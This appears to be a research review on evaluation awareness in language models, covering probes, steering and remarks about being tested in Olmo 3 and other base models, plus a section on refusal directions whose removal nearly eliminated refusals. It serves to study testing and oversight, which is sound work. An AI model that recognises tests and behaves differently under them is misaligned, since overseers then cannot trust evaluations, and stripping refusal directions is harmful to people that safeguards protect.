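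This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely to be the main explanation for probe scores on SAD, but it doesn't rule out all familiarity. The two sets of items share some texts, and a model that had seen both might show no advantage on either. The oversight items may also be harder to predict for unrelated reasons. And a model might recognise a text it can't reproduce. Manek did not test the benchmarks in the 2×2 data.

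It also matters for this question whether the models were base models, which Manek does not state. A comparison with the probe results of Nayan and colleagues suggests that the Llama models, at least, were instruction-tuned:

| | Manek | Nayan and colleagues, instruction-tuned | Nayan and colleagues, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 (layer 6) | 0.860 (layer 6) | 0.770 (layer 14) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 (layer 12) | 0.696 (layer 12) | 0.757 (layer 2) |

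The layer numbers here are calculated from the relative depths Manek reports. The scores for the Gemma models match neither version closely. But every Gemma and Qwen model gave a usable one-word answer to every item, which would be unusual for a base model. Completion tests are less informative for instruction-tuned models, because post-training has taught them to respond to a text rather than continue it. The same tests on base models would be better evidence.

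### Whether larger models rely less on format

Singh and Chaudhary found that larger models' stated reasons refer less to format and more to context, but this may not be true of models before post-training. They studied Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, Phi-3 Mini and Medium, and Llama 3 8B. They identify the Phi-3 models as instruction-tuned and do not describe any of the others as base models.

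The category of format-related reasons combines reasons about the layout of the task with reasons about artificial details, such as invented names. Between Gemma 3 1B and 12B, the share about layout fell from 43.5% to 33.5%, while the share about artificial details fell further, from 52.5% to 32.5%. In the largest Gemma model, layout was narrowly the most common reason.

Singh and Chaudhary's word-level analysis of the Phi-3 models gives the trend some support. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total effect on the answer in Phi-3 Mini but only 45% in Phi-3 Medium. The larger model apparently used more of the text, but the effect could still come from many small features of style.

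In another experiment, a language model rewrote 200 prompts that the models had classified as evaluation. The rewrites resembled workplace messages and replaced generic names with realistic ones. On average, 48.2% of the classifications changed to deployment. The presentation of a task therefore affects how the models classify it, but the rewriting changed the apparent purpose, format and names together, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

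### Controls that would settle the matter

Controlling for format may not remove differences in wording. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) gives an example from a different task, distinguishing human from machine writing. In two collections of abstracts, formatting features performed barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55), but a classifier based on word frequencies separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. Training the same kind of classifier on evaluation and deployment prompts would show how well vocabulary alone separates them. Researchers could then check whether a probe still separates the prompts that this classifier can't.

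Another control is to build the same probe on an untrained network with the base model's architecture but random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about tests, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, so a probe may find differences in them. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), three of six models of brain recordings classified sleep stages at least as well with random weights as after pretraining. Two sets of random weights for the same model gave scores that differed by 0.03 on average and by as much as 0.115, so one untrained network is not enough for a reliable comparison.

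The most direct control is to build and test the probe with matched prompts that differ only in purpose. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from contrastive pairs with the same topic, length and style, and argue that surface features are therefore unlikely to dominate it. But they tested it on benchmark questions and user conversations, which they acknowledge differ in all three. A direction learned from matched pairs could also still partly reflect style, since "AI evaluator" is a more technical phrase than "real user".

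It is difficult to tell whether a probe detects tests or only their format, because people often express purpose through wording and format. In one of Singh and Chaudhary's pairs, both prompts ask for the probability of drawing a heart from a pack of cards, but the deployment version mentions a tutoring app and the evaluation version has four lettered options. A better pair might introduce the same question with "The engineer wrote this to test the model" in one version and "The model wrote this to test the engineer" in the other. Both sentences contain the same words, so a classifier that uses only word counts could do no better than chance at telling them apart.

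Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied all of these controls to a base model, OLMo 2 1B, but for moral content. In the simpler of two datasets, a single word made a sentence morally loaded, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In the other, the moral meaning depended on how fairly neutral words combined, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. That probe learned from three types of sentence and had to classify a fourth. The table shows accuracy, where chance is 0.5:

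| | Word-count classifier | Probe on untrained network | Probe after 36,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loaded word | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Combination of words, new type of sentence | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

For single words, the word-count classifier shows that vocabulary alone could account for most of the probe's accuracy, so comparing the trained network only with the untrained one would exaggerate how much the model had learned about morality. For combinations of words, the trained network did much better than both controls, which is good evidence that it represented more than the words themselves.

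No published study appears to have used both a word-count classifier and an untrained network to check probes meant to tell tests from deployment. Nayan and colleagues list classifiers based on surface features among their methods but report no scores for them. A lack of computing power is unlikely to have prevented these checks, at least for small models, since Reblitz-Richardson ran the main experiments on one laptop in about six hours.

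## Olmo 3 followed from pretraining to reasoning training

The Gemma, Llama and Qwen pairs show a model before and after post-training, but their developers published neither the training data nor checkpoints from the stages in between. Ettinger and colleagues released both for Olmo 3, so researchers can find the stage at which a behaviour appears and then look for its source in the data.

Most of the relevant work uses Olmo 3 Think, a version that learns to write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the 7-billion-weight models are related. The base model goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR to become Think. Instruct, which doesn't write out its reasoning, branches off after SFT. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

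### The probe at four stages

Heidari and colleagues probed both the 7B and the 32B model at four stages: Base, SFT, DPO and Think. At each stage they computed a direction from their 16 contrastive pairs, then used it to score prompts from MASK (the honesty test) and WildChat (the collection of real users' conversations). Each test set had 100 prompts from each dataset, and they repeated the test with ten different draws. They used no prompts from either dataset to build the probe.

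They report that the AUROC exceeded 0.7 in the best layer at every checkpoint, including both base models. They plot the base models' results across layers but give no exact figures. The curves rise after SFT, and those for SFT, DPO and Think lie close together in no consistent order. The Olmo models scored below chance in several layers.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the base models' scores. With 100 prompts of each kind, an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.04 on a single draw, and averaging over ten draws reduces it. Choosing the best of several dozen layers would not raise such a score to 0.7. Systematic differences between the two sets of prompts could still produce a score that high. Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control, but only on the finished models.

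They also compared the probe directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| | Cosine similarity, 7B | Cosine similarity, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base and the later stages | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| SFT, DPO and Think with one another | at least 0.998 | at least 0.998 |

A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees, and 0.998 to less than 4 degrees. Heidari and colleagues conclude that post-training stabilises a direction the base model already has.

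The base direction survives in part, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always have a cosine close to 0. But the same 32 prompts produced the direction at every stage, and SFT adjusts an existing network, so a direction computed from an unrelated contrast, such as recipes against sonnets, might survive just as well. Likewise, the near-perfect agreement among the later stages could mean only that DPO and RLVR changed these activations very little. Cosines for a few unrelated contrasts would show whether either result is specific to testing.

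### Whether the stages are comparable

Part of the rise after SFT could come from where Heidari and colleagues read the activations, which was at the last token of the prompt after applying the model's chat template. That token is usually part of the template itself, such as a marker that opens the assistant's turn. SFT trains the model to start its answer from that position, so the activations there may come to summarise what kind of answer the prompt requires. A base model may hardly have seen the marker, so it would probably not have learned to gather that information there.

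Heidari and colleagues do not specify what layout the base models received. If it was plain text, the last token was the final word or punctuation mark of the prompt, so the comparison between Base and SFT involves two different kinds of token. With either layout, the base direction would differ from the later ones, which would agree closely with one another because they share a template. The table has this pattern, so it does not show that SFT changed how the model represents evaluation.

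The choice of token can matter a lot. For Nemotron 49B on MASK, the scores were reversed in the middle and late layers when Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens, but at the last token the probe separated the two sets of prompts only in the earliest layers. For the Olmo checkpoints, they report the AUROC only at the last token. A fairer comparison would probe every checkpoint on the same tokens of the same plain text, then repeat the test with the template.

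Another difficulty is that a base model could separate many MASK prompts from ordinary requests by recognising role-play or business correspondence. These prompts give the model a role and a reason to mislead someone. In one, a supermarket manager has to tell a customer that the shop is closing because the area is unsafe, when the shop has actually run out of money. Heidari and colleagues may have made the separation easier by removing WildChat conversations with system messages, where users often assign a role. Comparing MASK with real users' requests for role-play would have been a harder test.

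Even though the probe uses matched pairs, the base-model result is good evidence that the models distinguish tests from deployment on this pair of datasets, but weaker evidence of a more general ability.

### How often each stage mentions a test

Heidari and colleagues also measured verbalised evaluation awareness, meaning statements in a model's output that it may be under test. They gave each checkpoint 1,000 MASK prompts and sampled three responses to each. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 0 to 3, where 0 means no sign of awareness, 1 means a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 means explicit awareness, and 3 means the model changes its answer because it believes it is being evaluated.

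A smaller run, which served as the baseline for another experiment, used one response per prompt and always took the most probable token. The table gives the results of both runs, with the counts calculated from the published percentages:

| Checkpoint | Any sign, main run | Responses scoring 2 or 3, out of 3,000 | Any sign, smaller run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 0.5% | 10 | 0.3% |
| 7B SFT | 3.7% | 5 | 4.2% |
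| 7B DPO | 2.5% | 7 | 4.1% |
| 7B Think | 3.2% | 6 | 6.5% |
| 32B Base | 0.9% | 16 | 0.9% |
| 32B SFT | 3.4% | 2 | 3.8% |
| 32B DPO | 3.8% | 4 | 4.1% |
| 32B Think | 6.1% | 4 | 5.4% |

In both runs, the base models mentioned tests much less often than the later-stage models did. But the increase after SFT came entirely from weak or ambiguous mentions. In the main run, explicit mentions were more common in the base models, though still very rare.

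Those explicit signs probably don't show that the base models had a clearer sense of their situation. In the smaller run, none of the base models' responses scored 2 or 3, whereas about eight would have at the main run's rates. Random sampling makes a base model's text more likely to wander, perhaps into an imaginary exam or a discussion of chatbots, and a judge could mistake such a passage for awareness. The runs also had different limits on response length and different instructions for the judge, so sampling may not be the only reason their scores differed.

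Differences among the later stages are not very stable either. The 32B Think model mentioned tests almost twice as often as the 7B one in the main run, but less often in the smaller run.

The text also changes between Base and SFT because the base models answered directly, while the later checkpoints wrote out their reasoning. Writing out reasoning gives a model far more opportunity to speculate about why someone is asking. One way to control for this would be to suppress the later checkpoints' reasoning, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* did for a different purpose by starting each response with an empty reasoning section.

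The weak signs often refer to a test by the user rather than by the model's developers. Heidari and colleagues quote a response in which the 7B Think model, playing a bank's spokesperson, raises the possibility that the reporter is testing whether it will obey a rule against adding extra text. This remark is compatible with believing that the reporter is real.

Heidari and colleagues got very different rates with a second scoring rule, in which GPT-5.4 rated awareness from 0 to 100. It scored 9% of responses from the 7B base model and 15% from the 32B one above 0, compared with between 57% and 67% at the later stages. The researchers read 80 responses that had scored 0 under the original rule and at least 75 under the new one. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, and most of the rest reasoned about an assigned role or the user's instructions, so the original, stricter rule is probably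 more accurate. The researchers did not check either rule against human judgements.

### What a low correlation can show

Heidari and colleagues found that a base model's probe score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would mention a test. The rank correlation was at most 0.05 in any layer, compared with up to 0.15 for Think. Most of this increase could be due to how rarely the base models mention tests, rather than to a stronger link between a model's activations and what it writes.

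Suppose that a share p of responses contain a sign of awareness, and that the probe gives one of these a higher score than one of the others with probability A. If the judge's scores are treated as simply zero or positive, the rank correlation is approximately

ρ = (2A − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

In the 7B base model, p is 0.005, so even a perfect probe, with A equal to 1, would reach a correlation of only 0.12. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to an A of 0.70. In the 7B Think model, where p is 0.032, a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to an A of about 0.74. The link could therefore be almost as strong in the base model as in the Think model. But the experiment can't rule out that the base model has no link, because only 15 of its responses contained any sign of awareness and the best of many layers will look informative by chance.

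### Steering the base models

Steering avoids the problem of waiting for rare remarks. Heidari and colleagues added the probe direction to a layer's activations while the model wrote its response:

new activation = a + α × m × v

Here a is the original activation, v is the probe direction, m is the average length of the activations in that layer, and α is the strength. At most stages α ran from −1 to 1, with positive values pushing towards deployment and negative values towards evaluation. At a strength of −1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, so it can disturb the network considerably.

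Pushing towards evaluation raised the average awareness score by up to about 0.7 in the 7B Think model and 0.2 in the 32B one. The average would rise by 0.2 if one response in five went from a score of 0 to 1. Pushing towards deployment did not consistently lower the scores, but they were already almost zero.

The base models also responded to steering. In the 7B family, the largest effect grew at each stage. In the 32B family, it was highest in the base model, shrank after SFT, stayed about the same after DPO and partly recovered in Think. The 32B results conflict with the claim in the paper's abstract that the effects of steering grow at every successive stage. The 7B base model responded more strongly than the 32B one, so the largest effects in both base models must have been between roughly 0.2 and 0.7.

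In the base models, the layers that responded most were scattered across the tested part of the network. After SFT, the response was concentrated in fewer layers, and those layers stayed much the same through DPO and RLVR. Heidari and colleagues take this as further evidence that SFT shapes the representation.

These results are better evidence of the direction's content than an AUROC is, because adding the direction made the base models write text that the judge associated with evaluation. But the prompts used to build the probe contain phrases such as "AI evaluator", so adding the direction may just make a model write about evaluators, which wouldn't require it to represent its own situation.

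Steering with random directions would help show how much of the response came from disturbing the network, particularly in the base models, where the peaks were scattered. Heidari and colleagues report this control for their other analyses but not for steering. The comparison between model sizes is also uncertain, because they judged responses from steering at layers across nearly the whole 7B network but only at layers 22 to 40 of the 64-layer 32B network. They may have missed a stronger effect elsewhere in the 32B model.

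### Remarks about tests during pretraining

Heidari and colleagues started from the finished base models, so they can't show what happened during pretraining. They cite separate work that followed Olmo 3's written remarks from pretraining through post-training. It found that the remarks were negligible in pretraining, increased with SFT, decreased with DPO and increased again with RLVR.

The researchers used 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, including harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and tasks for AI agents. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, or 3,552 per checkpoint. They then used a language model to judge whether each chain of thought mentioned the possibility of being under evaluation.

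The researchers tested five pretraining checkpoints, from the untrained network to step 656,000. These models had not learned to write a chain of thought before answering, so the researchers used Think's format. The share of responses with a complete chain of thought rose from 0% to 68%, but at the last checkpoint only about 1.2% of the chains, or fewer than one in 100 of all responses, mentioned a test.

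By the end of pretraining, the low rate was not mainly due to the model failing to complete the format. But producing the right layout is much easier than using it to reason about a request, and a base model could fill the space with a summary or continuation of the prompt. The researchers warn that their pretraining results depend on the borrowed format. The early checkpoints provide even less evidence, because they produced almost no complete chains in which a remark could appear.

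The released base model went through midtraining and long-context training after the last pretraining checkpoint. In the same project, it mentioned tests in roughly 15% of cases on average across the five benchmarks, up from 1% at the end of pretraining. The researchers describe both rates as low.

An informal follow-up tested the checkpoints in between and attributed most of the jump to the long-context phase. This is weak evidence, because an AI agent ran the follow-up at a reader's request and there is no detailed account of the method. If the jump is real, "negligible during pretraining" describes the long first phase of pretraining but not the model that most people would download as Olmo 3 Base.

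The 15% is also much higher than the 0.9% that Heidari and colleagues found for the 32B base model. They used prompts about honesty, asked for a direct response and told the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. The other project used harmful requests and a format that encourages reasoning. A base model's rate of verbalised awareness evidently depends too much on the set-up to be described by a single figure.

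### The sources of the later changes

The public data offer a simple explanation for the rise after SFT. The researchers took 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO datasets and checked how often the accompanying responses mention a test:

| Responses | Written by | Share that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| DPO, preferred | Qwen3-32B | 8% |
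| DPO, rejected | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% |

A model trained to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about safety prompts will learn to speculate about tests, whether or not it has any sense of its own situation. These figures come from the 7B model's datasets. The project's RLVR checkpoints came from the 32B model, which has its own datasets, so the 32B figures could differ.

The rate was already high at the SFT checkpoints the researchers sampled and then declined slightly. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, by cbai-eval-awareness, replicates the first 100 steps of SFT with a checkpoint every 25 steps, so it could show how quickly the remarks appear.

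The sharp drop in the rate of remarks after DPO is harder to explain, because the preferred responses mention tests more often than the rejected ones. The researchers suggest that the rate fell because the model still trained on many preferred responses without such remarks. But DPO responds to the difference between preferred and rejected responses, and a simplified calculation based on that difference predicts a rise.

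Suppose that a response either mentions a test or doesn't, that nothing else about it matters, and that the two responses in a pair are independent. Let a be the share of preferred responses that mention a test and b the share of rejected ones. A pair in which both do so, or neither does, provides no information. The remaining pairs favour the remark in proportion to a(1 − b) and oppose it in proportion to b(1 − a). The odds that minimise the DPO loss are then

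new odds = old odds × [a(1 − b) / b(1 − a)]^(1/β)

where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. With a at 0.08 and b at 0.016, the term in square brackets is about 5.3. Even if β were 1, a model that mentioned tests 10% of the time would end up doing so 37% of the time. A smaller β would increase the rate further.

Something outside this calculation must have lowered the rate. DPO changes the probability of whole responses, so it may have promoted another quality of the preferred ones, such as more direct reasoning, that left less room for speculation about tests. The researchers had only one DPO checkpoint, so they could not see when the rate fell. Heidari and colleagues found no comparable drop on MASK, where the rate fell from 3.7% to 2.5% in the 7B model and rose slightly in the 32B model, so the effect may be specific to safety prompts.

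The rate rose again during RLVR. Across ten checkpoints of the 32B model, it increased by a factor of about 1.5 on average over the five benchmarks, and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, a safety benchmark with detailed and fairly realistic prompts. Fortress still had the lowest rates, below those for short, bare requests for harmful content.

Heidari and colleagues also cite Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that extending only the RLVR stage roughly doubled the rate. They compared Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which share all training before the extension. The model's responses during RLVR are not public, so researchers can't yet check whether remarks about tests earned higher rewards or increased along with something else, such as longer reasoning. The RL-Zero models skipped SFT, so if they began to mention tests more often during RLVR, that would show that RLVR can produce the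 behaviour without examples from DeepSeek-R1.

As on MASK, many of the remarks may be about the user. The judge counted "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", for example, which is a reasonable thing to think about someone who has just asked for dangerous instructions and does not imply that the model believes a developer is evaluating it. The model refused somewhat more often in responses that contained such a remark than in other responses to the same Fortress prompt. This gap tended to grow during RLVR but varied widely between checkpoints.

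### How both conclusions can be true

"Already present in the base model" and "negligible during pretraining" describe different measurements. A probe score only requires the model to process the prompt, while a written remark appears only if the model continues with someone reasoning about the situation who raises the possibility of a test. A base model could register that a MASK prompt differs from an ordinary request and still give almost no probability to a continuation in which anyone comments on the difference.

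Heidari and colleagues found that the probe separated MASK prompts from real conversations in base models with an AUROC above 0.7, yet fewer than 1% of the same models' responses to MASK prompts showed any sign of awareness. SFT could have raised that percentage by giving the model examples of responses that mention being tested, without making it any better at recognising tests.

The two conclusions also concern different points in training. The earliest models probed were the released base models, whose midtraining data already included instructions and written-out reasoning, while the finding of negligible verbalisation comes from checkpoints before midtraining. No published study appears to have applied a probe for evaluation awareness to Olmo 3's earlier checkpoints, so it is unknown whether the separation in its activations developed from ordinary text or only after midtraining began.

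## Whether released base models are free of instruction data

A released base model has not been through post-training, but it may have been trained on a lot of the same kind of text. The training data for the Olmo 3 and Qwen2 base models included instruction data. Web pages collected since late 2022 also include chatbot conversations, and benchmark questions and papers about AI evaluation are easy to find online. If a probe separates tests from deployment in a released base model, the model could have learned the distinction from any of this material rather than from ordinary text.

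### Instruction data before post-training

Olmo 3 is the best-documented case. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added no collections of question-and-answer pairs or chats in the first stage of pretraining. Such collections were too small to matter among trillions of tokens, and they affected benchmark scores so strongly that they could have made other data hard to compare. The developers saved them for midtraining, partly to prepare the model for post-training. Adding up their list of sources gives these shares of the midtraining tokens:

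| Kind of text | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Reddit discussions rewritten as multiple-choice questions |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3% | Other models' reasoning about mathematics, code and puzzles |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% | SFT data from Tülu 3; Flan, which puts older benchmarks into instruction templates |

Together these make up 28% of midtraining. The long-context phase then took about two-thirds of its tokens from the same mix. If the proportions stayed the same, the 7B base model was trained on about 38 billion tokens of this kind. They made up only 0.6% of its training text, but all of them came near the end. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about AI had most of their effect on a base model even when they appeared only in the last tenth of pretraining.

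The Tülu 3 examples mean that Olmo 3 Base had already trained on another assistant's post-training data. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's with blank lines. Models midtrained with the markers kept writing them in their answers, which cut the GSM8K score from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. Olmo 3 Base thus trained on many exchanges between users and assistants without the markers. This makes it more likely that part of the improvement Heidari and colleagues found after SFT came from learning to use the chat template.

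The question-and-answer data may matter more for recognising tests. GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit posts and comments as multiple-choice questions in seven formats, which supplied 101 million of the documents in the midtraining mix. DeepSeek-V3 similarly rewrote users' messages to produce Devbunova's benchmark-style deployment prompts. Because Olmo 3 Base was trained on so many test-style questions about casually discussed topics, its training probably encouraged it to represent the layout of a test separately from the topic.

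*OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan, an instruction dataset, in the midtraining mixture of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Developers have an incentive to keep including such data. When Ettinger and colleagues removed the instructions and reasoning from an intermediate version of their mix, the base model's scores fell in every category, and its mathematics score dropped from 48.7 to 43.1.

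The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) states that Alibaba mixed instruction data for many tasks into pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models, to make the model better at following instructions. Alibaba also used Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. The instruction data may help explain why base Qwen2 7B had the largest rise in compliance when Nayan and colleagues framed harmful requests as hypothetical, because a model trained on instructions is more likely to continue a request with an answer.

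However, the instruction data gave Qwen2 no obvious advantage in the probe results. The best-layer AUROC on the SAD oversight items averaged 0.73 for the Qwen2 base models, 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Llama (arithmetic). If the Gemma and Llama base models had no instruction data, this would suggest that such data makes little difference, but they may have had some too.

### Chatbot text on the web

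Developers can also train on instruction-style text unintentionally, because people post chatbots' answers online. Much of the text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes a dataset built from the archive, reports that a rough indicator of text written by language models rose steeply in recent releases of Common Crawl. The indicator doesn't measure how much of the archive consists of chatbot conversations.

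Common Crawl supplied 76% of Olmo 3's first-stage tokens, from pages collected up to the end of 2024. The way Ettinger and colleagues selected pages probably raised the share that resembles chatbot conversations. They trained a classifier to score each page's quality, using four collections as examples of good text. Three of these, OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, contain instructions to language models or conversations with them, and the fourth, ELI5, contains explanations from Reddit. Within each topic, they left out low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times.

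Heidari and colleagues took their deployment prompts from WildChat. The classifier favoured pages that resemble WildChat, though it did not add WildChat itself to the training text. Even before midtraining, Olmo 3 may therefore have trained on more text like these prompts than a model trained on unselected web pages, which could have made the deployment prompts easier to separate from the test prompts.

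Remarks about tests can reach the training data in the same way, because people quote and discuss comments such as the one Claude 3 Opus made about the out-of-place sentence. A base model could learn from those discussions that AI assistants sometimes suspect a test, even if its developers had removed every instruction dataset.

### Benchmarks and papers about evaluation

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes two ways a benchmark can end up in a web archive. Its creators may have taken the items from web pages, as with film reviews from IMDb, or someone may upload the finished dataset, for example to GitHub. An uploaded dataset is probably more useful for learning to recognise tests because it shows the items with their labels and layout, whereas nothing on a film review's original page shows that the review is also a test item.

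It is hard to say how common this is, because the number of reported cases seems to depend heavily on where people looked. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) compiled researchers' reports of test sets in pretraining data. There were 35 for C4, 32 for RedPajama v2 and 29 for OSCAR, all of which derive from Common Crawl, but only six for Common Crawl itself.

Ettinger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's midtraining data for passages that matched any benchmark in their evaluation suite and removed the matches, some of which were entire test or validation sets. The researchers concentrated on the later stages of training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end, so the first-stage text may still contain benchmark items.

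Removing the items also leaves plenty of text that resembles them. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the developers generated 100 similar problems for midtraining. A model could learn from these what a benchmark problem looks like without seeing any test problems.

The 2025 paper *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* argues that a model may also recognise a benchmark by inference from other data, and that useful benchmarks are likely to leave larger traces in public text. Academic documents collected up to December 2024 made up 13.6% of Olmo 3's first-stage tokens. The developers also gave extra weight to web pages about science and software, and midtraining included a crawl of scientific and educational sites that ran until June 2025. These documents could easily include papers about testing language models, such as the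 one that introduced SAD. A base model would need out-of-context reasoning to use those papers on an unfamiliar test.

### What is known about each model family

The table covers the base models in the main probe and behavioural studies. A dash does not mean that the developer left out instruction data, or that it has kept secret whether it used any.

| Base model | Instruction-style data before release | Other relevant information |
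|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 28% of midtraining tokens | Web text up to the end of 2024; developers removed known benchmark items from midtraining |
| Qwen2 | Yes | Qwen models wrote some of the pretraining text |
| Gemma 2 | – | Google filtered out unsafe text and evaluation sets |
| Gemma 3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 | – | Had a midtraining stage |
| Llama 3.2 | – | – |

At least five of the 13 base models in the main probe studies (three Qwen2 and two Olmo 3 models) had trained on instruction data, and the table doesn't rule this out for the other eight. Llama 3.1 had a midtraining stage, but midtraining can use many kinds of data, so this doesn't show whether Llama 3.1 trained on instruction data. All six families came out in 2024 or later, so any of them could have learned from chatbot text on the web.

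Google filtered evaluation sets out of Gemma 2's training data. If those sets included MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, memorised questions can't explain much of the AUROC of about 0.7 that probes reached on Gemma 2 base models with the 2×2 data.

### Refusal as a parallel case

Researchers have already had a similar argument about refusal, which many people assumed models learn only in post-training. In September 2024, one group gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They always took the most probable continuation and counted it as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models.

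The researchers also looked for a shared mechanism. They built a difference-of-means direction of length 1 from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. To remove the direction r from an activation c, they calculated

c′ = c − (c · r) r

which leaves an activation with no component along r. This nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. Directions from the chat models also worked in those base models, so chat training had apparently strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

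Commenters objected that these might not be pure base models. One suspected that the developers had done some safety training before release. Another pointed to the instruction data in Qwen2 and to Google's filtering of Gemma 2's training data, which could make refusals more likely by removing examples of people answering harmful requests.

The results for LLaMA 1 partly answer these objections. Its Common Crawl data date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests, which led one critic to withdraw an objection. But its refusals were short, and many were claims not to understand the request, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction also did not stop the refusals. The researchers could not tell whether this was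 because LLaMA 1 had seen no chatbot text or because it was a weaker model.

Another check in the same discussion used Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, an older public dataset. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. One commenter argued that a refusal is a plausible way to continue a conversation in which someone asks an assistant for something harmful.

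The refusal results show that a base model can learn behaviour associated with chatbots from text that predates them. Finding instruction data in a base model's corpus therefore doesn't prove that the model learned to recognise tests from that data. LLaMA 1 also shows that two models can behave similarly for different reasons, so equal probe scores in an old and a new base model wouldn't prove that they represent the same thing.

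The comparison has limits, because people refused requests online long before there were chatbots. They also wrote exams, so a model trained on older text could well learn to separate exam questions from casual messages. But it would have had little opportunity to learn to separate safety tests for AI assistants from ordinary conversations with them, because examples of both were rare before late 2022.

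### Experiments that could separate the sources

Researchers could apply the same probes to Pythia and LLaMA 1. If the probes separated tests from deployment as well in these models as in newer base models, the distinction would not depend on chatbot text or modern instruction data. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because these models are less capable and lack several possible sources of the distinction at once. Researchers would need to compare the drop with that of a probe for something unrelated, such as whether a text is about cooking. They would also need different contrastive pairs, because the prompts of Heidari and colleagues use the phrase "AI evaluator", which would have been unusual in older text.

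Olmo 3 allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can probe the same model before and after midtraining. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares first-stage checkpoints with released base models to study a different ability, so the method is practical. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the error rate of a probe for true statements in Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.151 after the first stage to 0.105 after midtraining, and was 0.111 in the released base model. In the 32B model, it fell from 0.103 after the first stage to 0.072 in the released base model.

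These results suggest that a probe for tests would probably improve during midtraining too, whether or not the new data taught the model anything about tests. Comparing it with an unrelated probe would help, but a given rise in AUROC means more when the score is already high. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, an AUROC corresponds to a gap of √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations between the class averages, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In this invented example, the AUROC of the probe for tests rises more, but the two gaps grow by almost the same amount:

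| Probe | AUROC before and after | Rise in AUROC | Gap before and after | Rise in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or deployment | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.74 → 1.09 | 0.35 |
| Unrelated topic | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.06 | 1.19 → 1.53 | 0.34 |

Even a larger gain for the test probe would not show which part of the midtraining data was responsible. Ettinger and colleagues compared two midtraining runs, one with instruction and reasoning data and one without. Probing both models would isolate the effect of those two kinds of data.

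The developers' method for choosing datasets would allow a finer comparison with modest compute. To assess a dataset, they usually trained a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens from the dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Researchers could separately test instructions, reasoning, multiple-choice questions and papers about AI evaluation in the same way, each time starting from the end of the first stage. There may not be 5 billion tokens of papers about AI evaluation, but the developers used smaller amounts for small datasets.

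These comparisons within Olmo 3 all start from a model that may already have been trained on text about AI evaluations in its first stage. To measure the effect of that text, researchers would have to pretrain a model without it. Tice and colleagues pretrained models on different text about AI, which shows that this is feasible at a moderate size. The most informative experiment would compare four models: one trained on everything, one without benchmark items, one without papers and discussions about AI evaluation, and one without either. Researchers would replace the removed text with unrelated text so that all four models trained on the same amount. No one appears to have published such a set of models.
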